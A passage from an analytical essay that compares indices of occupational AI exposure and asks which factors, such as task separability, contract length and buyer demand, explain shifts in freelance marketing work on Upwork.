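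Dominski and Lee, by contrast, found that higher exposure was associated with lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. Their index, as described in *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), uses newer models to rate tasks at five stages of AI progress. A marketer would therefore draw opposite conclusions from two careful studies of US workers that used different indices.

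### Why the choice of index matters so much

Some indices agree fairly well. Microsoft's scores have a correlation of 0.73 with the 2023 task ratings, even though they come from real conversations instead of judgments. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) scored tasks on theoretical grounds, such as how much training data exists and how much the work depends on unwritten knowledge. Its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the task ratings. However, they did not correlate positively with indices from before large language models, and Schaal reports a correlation of only 0.31 between two of those older indices.

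Exposure ratings can rank jobs similarly but differ widely in how much exposure they assign. Lund and colleagues, who work at the AI company Cohere, describe an experiment in which Yin, Vu and Persico gave the 2023 instructions to three newer models. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. The ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix thinking with physical work. An account director who supervises junior staff, reassures clients and attends photo shoots is close to both descriptions, while a copywriter is easier to rate.

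Combining indices helps to some extent. In earlier work that Lund and colleagues cite, Frank and others found that no single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a weighted combination explained 29.8% of the differences between occupations. The weights favour whichever scores are most informative about the outcome, so this result is weaker evidence of predictive power than it seems. A fairer test would set the weights before the outcome is known. Steele and Cruz avoid this problem by taking a simple average of five models to advise people on careers, but the average still leaves out any factor that all five models omit.

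### What the indices left out

All four indices measure what AI can do with a task but not how people buy it, which seems to matter a great deal for freelancers.

Average exposure can mislead because it hides how exposure is spread across tasks. Hampole and colleagues found that an occupation's share of a company's jobs fell by about 14.5% over five years when its average exposure was one standard deviation higher, but rose by about 7.5% when the exposure was more concentrated in a few tasks. For example, two marketers could both have an average exposure of 0.5, even if AI can do half of every task for the first, and all of the drafting but none of the client meetings for the second. The second marketer can spend the freed hours with clients, which makes her more valuable to the company.

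For a freelancer, the same concentration is a risk, because the client can stop buying the drafting and did not hire the freelancer for other work such as meetings. An index meant for freelance work should therefore probably include whether a client can buy a task separately, and this factor may have the opposite effect from the one it has in an index for employees.

The evidence for contract length is stronger than for the other missing factors. In the writing and translation work that Teutloff and colleagues studied, clients cut back mainly on short jobs. Because these jobs were all of the same general kind, differences in what AI can do are a less likely explanation. They may still play a part, since short jobs are often also simple.

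Adding seniority to an exposure index would improve its predictions for employees but not for freelancers. In the payroll data, employment fell for young workers and grew for older workers in equally exposed occupations. On Upwork, a strong record did not protect writers. Seniority in a company usually brings other duties, such as approving work and dealing with clients, while a veteran freelancer often sells the same kind of article as a beginner at a higher price.

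None of the indices includes the last factor, which is whether buyers want more when the price falls. Nobody has measured it separately for articles, videos and strategy. The table shows this factor for five categories on Upwork, along with whether a client can buy the work separately and check it easily. The entries in the middle three columns are judgments rather than data.

| Category | Easy to buy separately | Easy for the client to check | More orders if cheaper | Change in share of posts, year to mid-2026 |
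|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | yes | yes | few | −0.57 points |
| Art and illustration | yes | yes | unclear | −0.14 points |
| Lead generation and telemarketing | yes | yes | many | +0.38 points |
| Video and animation | less so | yes | probably | +1.38 points |
| Marketing, PR and brand strategy | less so | no | unclear | +0.20 points |

The added factors account well for the fall in writing work. A blog post is self-contained, short and easy to check, and a company with enough blog posts has little use for twice as many. The factors also explain what happened to strategy work. AI can speed it up, but a client can't judge a plan by reading it, because a weak one may look fine until the campaign fails.

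Each growing category needs a different explanation. Strategy is hard to check, video is hard to separate, and lead generation is neither, so its growth has to come from demand. Three adjustable factors could fit almost any set of results across five categories, and anyone who fills in the table today already knows the results in the last column.

A simpler explanation for video than these factors is that the early tools were worse at it, but that explains less of the latest figures. Video generators had been on sale for well over a year by the first half of 2026, and video still gained more share than any other kind of marketing work on Upwork.
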